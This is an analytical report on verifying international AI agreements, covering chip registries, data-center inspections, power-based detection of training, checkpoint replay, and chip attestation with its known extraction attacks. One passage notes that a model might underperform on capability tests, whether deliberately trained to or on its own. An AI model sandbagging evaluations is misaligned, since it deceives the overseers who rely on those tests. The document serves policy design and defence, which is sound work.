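Rules on openly released weights are the easiest to check. The RAISE Act defines deployment to include making a model available for copying and modification, so a developer that publishes weights must also publish a transparency report. Anyone can then download the model and examine it at home for as long as they like. A stricter rule, such as a ban on releasing certain models openly, would also be simple to check, because a release that anyone can download is hard to hide. But by the time an outsider notices a forbidden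 release, copies may be on computers around the world, and the developer cannot recall them.

### What someone must go inside to see

Weight security is different because testing it from outside would amount to a break-in. The RAISE Act requires a framework to describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from theft and tampering. The published description may leave out a good deal, since the Act allows redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. These redactions are reasonable because a detailed public account of the defenses would help a thief, but they leave a foreign government with little more than the developer's assurance that the weights are secure.

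To judge the defenses properly, an expert would have to see who can reach the weights, how the company records their use, and whether employees follow the rules when they are busy. The expert would probably have to work inside the company, with access to its systems. The developer would have good reason to object, since an inspector who learns how a model is protected also learns the weaknesses in that protection. None of the Act's ten sections gives New York officials, let alone foreign ones, an express right to enter.

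Weight security matters for misuse because no developer monitors how a stolen model is used. A company can close the account of a customer who keeps asking about pathogens, but it cannot cut off a thief who has a private copy. A misuse rule that ignored weight security would leave out one of the most direct routes to misuse, but including it would require a check nearly as intrusive as some of those for development limits.

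Incident reports have a similar weakness. Under the Act, unauthorized access to a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Developers would therefore probably not have to report a theft that has not yet hurt anyone, or a failed attempt to get help with a weapon, which is the kind of information Chan wants governments to share. The reports developers do file are exempt from the state's public-records law, and the annual summaries, which start in 2028, will contain only anonymized totals. If a summary shows no incidents, a reader abroad can't tell whether none happened or none were reported.

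Customer checks by cloud providers would raise the same problem even if New York required them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board cites banks, which must verify customers' identities to prevent money laundering, as a precedent for having private companies do such checks. A legislature can write the same duty into law in a page or two. But to learn whether a provider turns away suspicious customers, someone has to read its records, which contain the names and business of people who have done nothing wrong. A customer who fails the check may also rent chips in a country without such a rule.

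The Board concludes that self-reporting does not replace external oversight. It lists four ways to check on developers: audits by people, records that are hard to falsify, devices built into the hardware, and legal protection for whistleblowers. Whistleblowing is the least intrusive of these for a state, because the person with the information is already inside the company. New York's attorney general, who on 17 November 2026 announced a unit to enforce the Act, has encouraged complaints from employees of AI companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). A foreign government could not count on such help, since an employee who took a company's secrets abroad might well be prosecuted at home.

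New York plans to supplement paperwork with independent evaluations of advanced systems by a new research center at Binghamton University, which will also help the state review companies' frameworks, Infobae reports. The office that runs the system got its first full-time employee only in September 2026, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026), and many governments would have to start with less capacity.

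### Which misuse rules stay cheap to check

How much work and access a check takes depends heavily on how states word the rule. A small staff of lawyers can check a rule that requires every state to pass a law against AI-assisted attacks, set penalties and make companies report incidents. If the rule requires safeguards on public models to withstand a certain amount of expert effort, skilled testers have to repeat their work with each new model, which costs money but still requires no access to the country. Documents and outside tests won't be enough to check a rule that developers must keep weights secure, that cloud providers must actually turn away suspicious customers or that companies must report every incident.

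Most countries would never face those more intrusive checks on weights. Chan notes that American and Chinese laboratories develop the vast majority of the top models, so inspectors would have few sites to visit, most of them in those two countries. A government without a frontier developer would mainly have to submit its laws, although it might also have to answer for its cloud providers. The United States and China would have to open their leading companies to outsiders to enforce a rule that, in Zheng's view, was not supposed to constrain either of them. Both are permanent members of the Security Council, so either could veto a resolution requiring them to do so.

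## What would it take to account for the world's AI chips?

Most proposals for checking a limit on frontier AI development start with the chips, because a government that trains a forbidden model in secret will not describe it in a national report, and outsiders cannot test a model that nobody has released. Compute accounting means keeping a verified record of how many AI chips exist, where they are and how much computing they do. With a good enough record, outsiders could judge whether anyone has enough unexplained chips to break the limit.

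### Why limits are written in compute

Nobody can measure what a model can do before it exists, but a developer knows roughly how much computing a planned training run will take, and larger runs have tended to produce more capable models. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues for monitoring training compute in the near term because a large run needs chips, power and coordination, and can leave evidence before the model is finished.

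Compute is still only a rough measure of capability, and it becomes less accurate over time. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and Thiergart (2024) cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of capability to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 chips in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024, so a fixed cap would allow more capable models every year. Daley adds that reasoning models can gain new abilities without more training by computing for longer when they answer.

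Proposals also differ on where to set the cap. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for checking or limiting AI development. Four of them cap the total compute used for training, at levels ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference.

The threshold in New York's RAISE Act, 10²⁶ FLOP, lies within that range and can serve as an example cap. The chips in the earlier training example sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, roughly as much as Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. A run of that size would take about 2.9 million chip-days on such chips, which is about 29,000 chips for 100 days or 8,000 chips for a year. An accounting system for this cap has to be able to detect when that many chips are missing.

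### Records from the chip makers

AI chips are easiest to count at the factory. According to Scher and Thiergart, fewer than twenty plants fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. There are even fewer key suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten note that three companies make the high-speed memory these chips need, and that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print their finest circuits.

Chip makers would hand over their production and sales figures, and inspectors might visit the plants to compare the figures with actual output. Most of this burden would fall on places with large chip industries, such as Taiwan and South Korea. A country that imports all its chips would have little to disclose at this stage, because others would have counted the chips before they arrived.

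China is a harder case because it has a large chip designer of its own. Huawei overtook Nvidia during 2025 as the main source of AI computing power in China, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the AI industry. The Chinese government would have to let outsiders check Huawei's output, or the world total would leave out many of China's newest chips.

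Researchers already make rough counts without special access. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database draws on company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. It converts chips into "H100-equivalents" based on their rated speed, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. Most of its 90 percent confidence intervals span about a factor of two, which is precise enough to follow the industry but far too coarse to police a treaty.

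### A registry of owners and locations

Sales records go out of date when the buyer moves or resells the chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that makers, sellers and resellers report each transfer to a registry, which could eventually give every advanced chip its own digital identity. Under the scheme in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), national customs officers would compare shipments with the registry and seize undeclared chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likens such a registry to the accounts that states keep of nuclear material and judges it feasible in the near term.

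Chips already in use can enter a registry only if someone declares or finds them. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), gives each state 120 days to submit a register of its covered clusters of AI chips. The state must list the location, type and number of the chips, the connections between them, and serial numbers where it has them. After that, it must give at least 14 days' notice before moving chips, even within its own borders. It also may not destroy chips without oversight, because it could otherwise report a chip as scrapped and keep using it somewhere else.

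Such a register would give the treaty body a map of a country's computing industry. It would include military clusters unless the treaty exempted them, and an exemption would leave an obvious place to hide a forbidden run. The draft cites START I, the 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear arms, as a precedent for sharing this kind of information without publishing it. The parties to that treaty exchanged the locations of their declared weapons in a classified agreement.

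A list of owners and locations would still not show who uses the chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that some Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips in data centers abroad. Even an accurate registry could place those chips in Malaysia, for example, without showing that a laboratory in China was using them to train a model.

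### Physical counts

Someone also has to check that the declared chips are at their registered locations. Scher and Thiergart propose sending international inspectors into data centers to look for a random sample of the listed chips. MIRI's *Summary* of their report says governments could start such inspections almost immediately with existing technology.

Inspectors can check even a very large registry with a small random sample. If 1 percent of the listed chips are not in their places, inspectors who check 300 serial numbers at random have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one chip missing. If only 0.1 percent are missing, they need to check about 3,000 for the same chance. But this method cannot detect chips that were never registered, because the sample is drawn from the registry.

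Chips could also move between visits, so Scher and Thiergart suggest security cameras and controls around the building. The host state would have to let foreign inspectors into its data centers and perhaps let them leave cameras there, and the inspectors may see more than the chips' serial numbers.

### Location checks built into chips

A chip could instead help prove its own location. A server sends it a message, the chip replies using a secret digital key, and the server measures the delay. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometers away. Several servers in different places can narrow down the area. The host state has to allow the chips to exchange these messages, but it doesn't have to let anyone in, and it may reveal only a chip's approximate location.

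The method depends on keeping the key secret, since anyone who extracted it could make another device pass for the chip. H100s already contain such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand a determined government with physical access. In 2024 they estimated that better-protected chips would take at least two years to develop and then more than a year to make up most of the world's stock. Attaching a tamper-proof device to existing chips might be quicker, but someone would first have to find the chips. Rival states would also have to trust that nobody had built a secret weakness into the design.

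The United States is moving toward location checks for a different purpose, to stop smuggling. The proposed Chip Security Act would require them on advanced chips before export, starting within 180 days of becoming law, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. A House of Representatives committee approved the bill in March 2026, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reported. Late in 2026, with the bill still pending, Nvidia said it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use its tracking technology. An importing country has little say beyond refusing the chips. If it buys them, an American company knows where they are, and under the bill that company would have to alert Washington to suspected diversion. A treaty could give the same information to an international body.

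### The search for undeclared sites

None of these steps would find a data center that a state had left off its list if the chips inside were also missing from the records. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to check an agreement and sorts them into three classes by whose cooperation they need. Inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers need the consent of the suspected state. Location tracking and automatic reports from chips need rules that bind the hardware makers. Governments can use the other five, which the paper calls "national technical means", more or less on their own: satellites and other remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers.

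Satellites require nothing from the host state, though a treaty could oblige it not to interfere with them. They work best on large sites, which need distinctive cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program that classified images of buildings recognized every data center above 10 megawatts, about what 10,000 H100s draw, but missed all four smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks much like that of a hospital or hotel, so sharper images may not help.

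A large data center also draws a lot of power around the clock, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. To use this clue, a foreign government needs figures from the electricity companies, which it can get only with the host country's cooperation or by spying. Customs records might show that a country imports more chips than its declared sites need, and banks could flag unusually large purchases of AI hardware. Exporting countries and foreign banks hold many of these records, so the importing country may not have to disclose anything. Neither source would help much with chips that a country makes and sells at home.

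Whistleblowers can report what satellites cannot detect, if the state lets employees speak to outsiders and protects them afterward. A state with something to hide would try to stop them, so Wasil and colleagues suggest regular interviews with staff, which also require the state's permission.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat satellite images and open sources as useful but less robust supplements. They give more weight to whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence work, although they call the effectiveness of all three unclear. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could find most sites with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents if nobody tried to hide them, but they cannot rule out that a state could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000. The 29,000 chips in the example fall within that range, so a search from outside could miss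 the entire run.

### Why MIRI would track chips before buildings

Scher and Thiergart want states to concentrate on tracking chips, partly because the search for data centers is weak. Developers are getting better at spreading a single training run over several data centers, and a treaty would give a state that wanted to cheat a reason to use many small sites. A site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Inspectors who watched only the largest buildings would miss it.

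Scher and Thiergart argue that requiring states to declare all medium and large data centers would be intrusive, because the rule would cover many buildings that have nothing to do with AI, including some that run secret government networks. They cite an estimate that AI accounted for less than a fifth of the power that data centers used. That 2024 figure is probably too low now, but inspectors who enter a building to look for AI chips would still learn about everything else in it. A chip registry would not affect buildings without AI chips.

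Scher and Thiergart argue that the narrow supply chain makes chips easier to follow than data centers, because inspectors can count each chip when it is made and track it from then on, though they recommend that states monitor both. The argument is convincing for new chips, but counting chips at production doesn't help much with the millions already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if states tracked all new production, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, at the start of the agreement. But they also expect this search to be the first part of the system to fail as limits get stricter.

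### How accurate the count must be

Suppose the world had 10 million chips like the one in the example, and a registry missed 1 percent of them. The 100,000 missing chips could carry out three runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once.

The real stock is larger. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million chips, which appears to be a count of H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year. At that rate, the stock would reach about 50 million by the end of 2026.

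| Chips in the world | Chips missing at a 1 percent error | 100-day runs they could carry out at once | Largest error that leaves too few for one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million (assumed) | 100,000 | 3 | 0.29 percent |
| 20.2 million (end of 2025) | 202,000 | 6 | 0.14 percent |
| 50 million (projected for end of 2026) | 500,000 | 17 | 0.06 percent |

To rule out even one hidden run of this size, a registry would therefore have to cover more than 99.9 percent of the world's chips. A cheat willing to wait a year would need only 8,000 chips, so the registry could miss no more than about 0.02 percent of the projected stock.

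Public information falls far short of this. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to a particular company. It attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole, and the rest belonged to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace much of the remainder but would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for, enough for 34 runs at once. Chipmakers' records would surely reduce that number, but smuggling would still leave some chips unaccounted for. Epoch AI excludes smuggled chips from its ownership figures and cites an estimate that more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips reached China illegally in 2024 alone.

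These calculations assume the worst case, since missing chips are dangerous only if one party can gather enough of them. Many are probably in universities and small companies, or no longer work. Concentrated ownership also helps, as five American companies held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If their records were perfect, the registry could miss about 0.5 percent of everyone else's chips before enough were missing for one 100-day run.

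Growth in the number of chips makes a registry look more effective than it is. If states tracked every new chip from now on, the older untracked chips would soon be a tiny share of the total, but a million untracked chips could still do as much computing as before, until they wore out.

How much risk to accept is a matter of judgment. Daley argues that governments have to decide how large a secret run the system must catch, how reliably and how soon, and that opponents of an agreement can always demand more certainty. A government that feared a single hidden run might insist on 99.9 percent coverage, while one that wanted only early warning of a large secret program could accept much less.

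### How intrusive accounting would be

On the six dimensions of intrusiveness, chip accounting mostly falls in the middle, but its parts differ a good deal.

| Dimension | Maker records and registry | Physical counts | Location checks in chips | Search from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders examine | Sales, owners, sites | Chips and serial numbers | Approximate location | Buildings, power, trade |
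| Where | At a desk abroad | Inside data centers | Remotely | From space or abroad |
| Who | International staff | International inspectors | A treaty body or the chip maker | Rival governments |
| Trigger | Routine | Routine, or suspicion | Routine | Suspicion, or general watching |
| How often | At every transfer | At intervals, or continuously with cameras | Continuously | Continuously |
| Who keeps the information | The treaty body, in confidence | The treaty body, in confidence | Whoever runs the servers | The government that collected it |

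The burden would fall very unevenly across countries. Since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Most other countries would have few chips to list and few sites to open for inspection.

The list itself would be sensitive for the two largest holders, companies and governments. Companies would reveal how much capacity they have, which rivals can now only guess at. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, for example, ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Governments would reveal more. Daley warns that chip inventories, combined with data on how the chips are connected and used, could show a rival how fast a state can mobilize its computing power and which sites support national security work.

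Outsiders would learn almost nothing from a registry about what the chips compute. The entry for a cluster of 29,000 chips could list the same owner, address and serial numbers whether the chips were answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model.

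## What would inspectors need to see in data centers and training runs?

Counting chips doesn't show whether they are training models or serving users, so a government that says its 29,000 chips are used only to answer customers' questions needs another way to prove that to a rival. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a 2026 post by Amodo, a company that builds hardware for such checks, lists three claims a state might have to prove: that its chips are doing only inference, that the model they serve has passed certain tests, and that training follows agreed code and data.

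Some of these claims take much more access to prove than others. The table lists the kinds of access, roughly in the order inspectors would need them.

| What inspectors examine | Question it helps answer | What it may expose | What outsiders cannot tell without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The building | Could this site carry out a large training run? | Layout, capacity, physical security, other tenants' equipment | Which sites they can safely ignore |
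| Activity | Are the chips training a model? | How busy the site is, who its customers are | Whether a capable site is training or serving users |
| The training run | Does the run match what the developer declared? | Code, training data, weights | Whether a permitted run broke its conditions |
| Test results | Did the model in use pass the agreed tests? | Weights, secret test questions | Whether the developer tested a different model |
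| People | Is anyone hiding a violation? | Anything the staff know, including military work | Projects that leave no trace at declared sites |

### The building

Training a large model takes far more communication between chips than inference does, because thousands of chips each work on part of the data and must constantly exchange corrections to the weights. A few dozen to a few hundred closely linked chips are enough to answer users, and separate groups hardly need to communicate. An inspector who has the building's plans, looks at the chips and follows the cables can therefore judge whether a site could carry out a large training run. Scher and Thiergart want inspectors to rule out sites that could not, so that the owners of those sites face no further checks.

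A state could also rewire a site to make it unsuitable for large training runs. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and much slower links to everything outside. The slow links would carry text answers easily but would delay training. Inspectors would check the cabling, and cameras would show whether anyone changed it later. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which such limits separated training from inference.

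Limiting link speeds is attractive because nobody has to read any code. But it restricts lawful work, since services that handle images or video may need faster links than the limit allows. It could also stop working if developers find ways to train with less communication over those links.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that inspector visits take a lot of labor and leave gaps between them. Cameras can cover some of those gaps, and seals on equipment can show whether anyone has opened it.

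*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty that would also require a chip register, goes much further. It provides for continuous on-site checks at every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. If the treaty body could not determine what a cluster was doing, the owner would have to switch it off, and inspectors would confirm that it stayed off.

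Arms control offers a precedent for keeping inspectors on site continuously. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate. Watching the gate would be much less useful at a data center, because a forbidden model can be sent out through a network cable or run inside the building.

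Armed forces and intelligence agencies would probably resist even a visit. The draft treaty lets the treaty body rely more on automated devices and less on foreign visitors at sensitive sites. It also calls for states to keep AI chips apart from other computers, so that inspectors see less unrelated equipment. But its drafters acknowledge that states may consider it unfair if some sites face less intrusive checks than others.

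### Power, traffic and logs

Inspectors who have seen a data center know what it could do, but they still have to find out how it is being used. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says outsiders could verify, now or in the near future, how computing is divided between training and inference.

One clue that a data center is training a model is a regular cycle in its power use. During training, the chips typically draw high power while they calculate and less while they exchange results, in a cycle of about one second. Inference has no such regular cycle, because the mix of requests keeps changing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method for detecting the training cycle with a single power meter outside the operator's control.

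In simulations, five minutes of readings were enough to detect at least 96 percent of training runs when the operator didn't try to hide them, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases without a training run. Over a full day, the method detected at least 87 percent of runs even against the best concealment the researchers found. In small-scale tests, training an equally good model with that concealment took about 1.9 to 3.7 times as much computing.

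These results are promising, but they come from simulated data centers. The method detects a regular cycle, so other work with a similar cycle can trigger it. Kimpson and colleagues also assumed that one job accounted for 90 percent of the peak computing load, with small training jobs always running in the background. So their results don't show that a meter could detect a modest amount of training at a site that mostly serves users. Meter readings also don't reveal which model the chips are training or whether the agreement allows it.

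In 2024, Scher and Thiergart doubted that outside measurements alone would work against a determined state, and suggested adding a brief inspection of the code. An inspector would read the code for a permitted job while recording the site's power use and network traffic. Later, the inspector could check whether new readings matched the recorded ones without seeing the code again, but would have to return after every major change. To reduce the risk of leaks, Scher and Thiergart suggested using inspectors who live at the site and have limited contact with their home country.

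Operators could also keep logs of which jobs ran on which chips and for how long. Since an operator could falsify a log, inspectors would need to repeat some of the jobs in a data center that both sides trust and compare the results. Under the scheme in MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the operator commits to its records in advance and the inspectors check only a random sample.

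A meter shows how busy a site is, and a rival might use that to work out when a military is preparing an operation. Logs can reveal much more, because a log detailed enough for someone to repeat a job has to include the code and the input. For inference, the input may be a customer's private question.

### The training run

The draft treaty bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and permits runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. At the lower end of that range, 16 H100s could finish a run in about a week. Inspectors would check that supervised runs used only approved methods.

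To check a declared run, inspectors can use its checkpoints, the copies of the model that developers save during training. They load one checkpoint, train it for a short stretch with the declared code and data, and see whether they arrive at the next checkpoint. A match is good evidence that the developer described that stretch truthfully. Inspectors can test the whole account by repeating this for a few randomly chosen stretches, which takes a fraction of the original run's computation. Scher and Thiergart think the method could confirm practically every property of a run, including its size, its data and the design of the model.

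Repeating the training also reveals a great deal, because whoever does it needs the code, the data and the weights. Scher and Thiergart expect that, in some situations where states would want such checks, this material would be among a government's most closely guarded secrets, comparable to the location of its nuclear weapons. The training data may also contain medical records, bank details or classified documents. The draft treaty would let inspectors see the data for supervised runs, with restrictions such as logging their access.

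States might prefer to check only the total compute used in each run, which exposes less information. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests that totals would probably not be enough. If a developer has found a much more efficient training method, the improvement will be in the code, and an inspector who only adds up FLOP will miss it.

Most of the technology for repeating training while keeping its details secret is still immature, but giving inspectors more access can make up for some of that. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors could read the code running on the chips, which would need little new research. The developer would then have to trust the inspectors with its secrets.

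### Test results

States might agree to release only models that pass certain tests, or might want to test each other's models to see how quickly they are improving. Scher and Thiergart set three conditions for a test that rivals can rely on: the inspectors test the right model, neither side can steal the other's secrets, and the test measures what it is supposed to measure.

Inspectors can compare hashes to confirm that the model in service is the one that was tested. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and changing even one weight in the file changes the code. If the hashes match, the two models are almost certainly identical. Developers often modify a model between outside testing and release, so the hashes may differ for innocent reasons. Inspectors would then need a reliable record of every change.

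Keeping secrets from the other side is harder. The blind test described earlier would hide the weights from the inspectors and the questions from the developer, who could otherwise train the model to give harmless answers. Until states trust such a test, inspectors could watch the developer's staff run tests in person, but the developer would have to let foreigners into one of its most sensitive workplaces.

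Even an honest test of the right model can underestimate its abilities. Testers may not know how to bring them all out, and the developer may have deliberately trained the model to perform badly. Some researchers also worry that a model might underperform without being trained to. MIRI wrote in 2026 that AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. A high score on a test of dangerous skills is therefore much stronger evidence that a model has those skills than a low score is that it lacks them.

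### The people who do the work

Scher and Thiergart propose holding staff interviews on neutral ground and guaranteeing the employees' safety. Whistleblowers would get asylum and a way to report that can withstand intense state surveillance. The pool of people to protect or question is fairly small, since the draft treaty estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to contribute to the research it would restrict.

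Baker and colleagues write that such programs could start with relatively little preparation, whereas most of the technical methods need years of work. How well the programs work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A secret run that needs hundreds of engineers is more likely to leak than one that a few trusted officers can manage. Interviews also fail if the people who know are good liars. Better lie detectors might help, but governments could abuse them.

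The information people can give is hard to limit. An engineer who can confirm the size of a run probably also knows how the model works, and may know which military units use it. Baker and colleagues therefore want whistleblowers to report privately and only on narrowly defined violations. Even so, a government that promised not to punish citizens for giving some of its secrets to foreigners would be conceding a lot.

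### Why access helps a rival

The transparency-security trade-off arises at each of these steps, because evidence that reassures other states may also help them compete with the inspected state or attack it. Harack and colleagues cite *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, a 2020 article on this trade-off by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. For some agreements, there may be no level of access that both proves compliance and keeps a state's secrets safe.

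Harack and colleagues think the severity of the trade-off depends on how sensitive the information is, how much unrelated information comes with it, and how much the rival already knows. For example, a power meter at a well-known commercial data center might reveal little that competitors couldn't estimate, but the same meter at an intelligence agency could show when its analysts were busiest. An inspection gives away no further secrets if the rival's spies have already learned everything it would reveal.

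Training runs are particularly hard to inspect because the evidence of compliance is valuable. An inspector who reads a developer's code to check that a run is small enough may learn how to train a better model with the same computing power.

A state may also refuse access for reasons unrelated to the rule. According to work that Harack and colleagues cite, Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors because he feared they would expose his security apparatus to foreign attack. Outsiders cannot easily distinguish that kind of secrecy from an attempt to hide a violation. An agreement could treat every refusal as a breach in itself, as Baker and colleagues mention. But a state that had kept to the limit might then have to choose between breaking the agreement and giving up an unrelated secret.

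Baker and colleagues warn that careless checking could leak secrets, slow innovation and concentrate power in the hands of whoever controls the system. They are especially cautious about devices that can both monitor chips and switch them off, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

### How to prove that nothing happened

A limit on training requires a state to prove that it did not carry out a forbidden run. Harack and colleagues explain that this is much harder than proving the opposite, because a state can prove that it has a powerful model by demonstrating it, but no demonstration can prove that it doesn't have one. Similarly, a state can let inspectors follow a known research team's work and still be unable to show that it has no other team.

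Baker and colleagues divide the problem into three parts: inspectors have to establish that declared work follows the rules, that known data centers do no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centers. Dealing with hidden sites requires chip registries and intelligence agencies. At known sites, inspectors can make use of the limit on how much work a chip can do in a day.

Suppose a site has 100,000 chips like the ones in the earlier example. In 100 days, they provide 10 million chip-days of computing. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days, so the state can rule out such a run at this site by accounting for a little over 71 percent of those chip-days. With a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, a forbidden run needs only about 29,000 chip-days, so the state has to account for more than 99.7 percent.

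An honest developer's records may not add up that precisely. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, and in an example from Scher and Thiergart, a run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP actually takes 1.5 × 10²⁵. Twenty such runs would leave 10²⁶ FLOP unaccounted for, as much as a forbidden run uses in the example. Inspectors would have to confirm that the chips had repeated those calculations. Slow links between groups of chips avoid this problem because they make it impractical to use the groups together for a large run, regardless of what is in the records.

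### Reinforcement learning and scattered training

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results, makes training harder to distinguish from inference. The model generates its attempts through inference, so chips that seem to be serving users may be doing part of a training run.

Inspectors could then no longer treat all inference as harmless when they account for a site's time. Kimpson and colleagues' results may not apply either, because they studied training in which all the chips go through each step together. To find out what a batch of inference was for, inspectors might have to learn who asked the questions and what happened to the answers. This could expose customers' conversations and the tasks and scoring methods a developer uses to improve its models. Proving the negative would therefore require more evidence, and more sensitive evidence.

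When a training run is spread over many sites, inspectors at one site might see only a small, apparently lawful job. To learn whether it was part of a larger run, they would have to compare it with jobs at other sites, perhaps in other countries. Google has already trained a version of its Gemini model across several data centers, and Harack and colleagues assume that such training will become possible with little loss of efficiency.

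A state with more chips also has to account for a larger share of their time. Ten sites like the one in the example would provide 100 million chip-days in 100 days, but a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would still need only 2.9 million. The state would therefore have to account for about 97 percent of the chip time across all ten sites, compared with 71 percent at one.

Inspectors would need the right to examine any small job, but they would not have to examine every one. Harack and colleagues note that a large run split into a thousand pieces would probably show up in a random sample. Scher and Thiergart fear that even sites with a few hundred chips may be hard to exempt, so universities and companies that have never trained a frontier model could also face inspections.

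Harack and colleagues judge that states could not yet verify rules on what data centers compute, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. The draft treaty's writers warn that delay could make verification harder. Their plan focuses on preventing the training of new models, which they consider much easier to check than whether anyone is using an existing model for dangerous work. If developers train dangerous models before an agreement takes effect, inspectors will also have to monitor how people use them.

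## How far can technology reduce what inspectors see?

Human inspectors can't forget what they learn from a developer's code, so several groups of engineers want a device or a calculation to check the code instead. It would reveal only the answer to one question that both governments had agreed on, such as whether a training run exceeded the cap.

Nuclear arms control has a precedent in CIVET, a system that analyzes sensor readings from a warhead and gives inspectors only a go or no-go result, according to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that both sides can examine a program in full before it runs, which nobody can do with an inspector's memory. The program can also protect the inspectors' secrets. Their test of whether a model could help design a biological weapon, for example, may itself contain dangerous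 knowledge.

The UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have tried a small-scale blind test of this kind. They were willing partners, and rival governments would have far more reason to attack the system.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways, or layers, to check an agreement. Three rely on people, through whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence work. The other three use security features inside chips, recorders on network cables, and sensors that measure things like power use. Baker and colleagues think each layer, if fully developed, could check compliance by itself, and that several together would be harder to fool.

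### Chips that sign their own records

Many chips have secure boot, a feature that lets them start only with approved system software. That software could record which code and data a chip used, then sign the record with a secret key stored in the chip. An inspector could check the signature and confirm that a model came from a particular training run without seeing the run. The host (the state or company that operates the chips) must not be able to skip or delete a record, so secure boot would have to stay on permanently.

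A related feature, confidential computing, lets two parties encrypt their data so that only one agreed program on particular hardware can use it. The hardware then signs the result to confirm that the program produced it. Nvidia already offers this on its Hopper and Blackwell chips.

Chips that record their own work would give inspectors the most direct view, since every other method must infer that work from outside. But the host keeps the chips in its building and can attack them with laboratory equipment. In 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University tapped the memory connection of recent server processors and extracted keys that sign such records. They could then run unprotected work on an AI chip and still pass Nvidia's check.

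Intel (2025) responded that it still considers physical attacks of this kind outside the scope of its protection. A cloud customer might accept that, because a cloud company has little reason to attack its own machines. It is a much bigger problem for a treaty, because the party hosting the machines is the one suspected of breaking the rules.

Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough today to protect commercial models, but he would not rely on it to keep state secrets from the United States or China. Some flaws are in the hardware, so fixing them would mean replacing chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion, and that many chips would provide only about a fifth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

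### Recorders on the network cables

A network tap is a device that copies the traffic on a cable, so it can monitor existing chips without relying on their security features. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting taps on all the cables between a data center and the outside world. Combined with the audit in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the check would work like this:

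1. The host closes every other route for data, and guards and sensors confirm that it stays closed.
2. The tap calculates a hash of each slice of traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspecting state. The host keeps the traffic itself.
3. The inspecting state later picks some hashes at random and asks for the traffic behind them.
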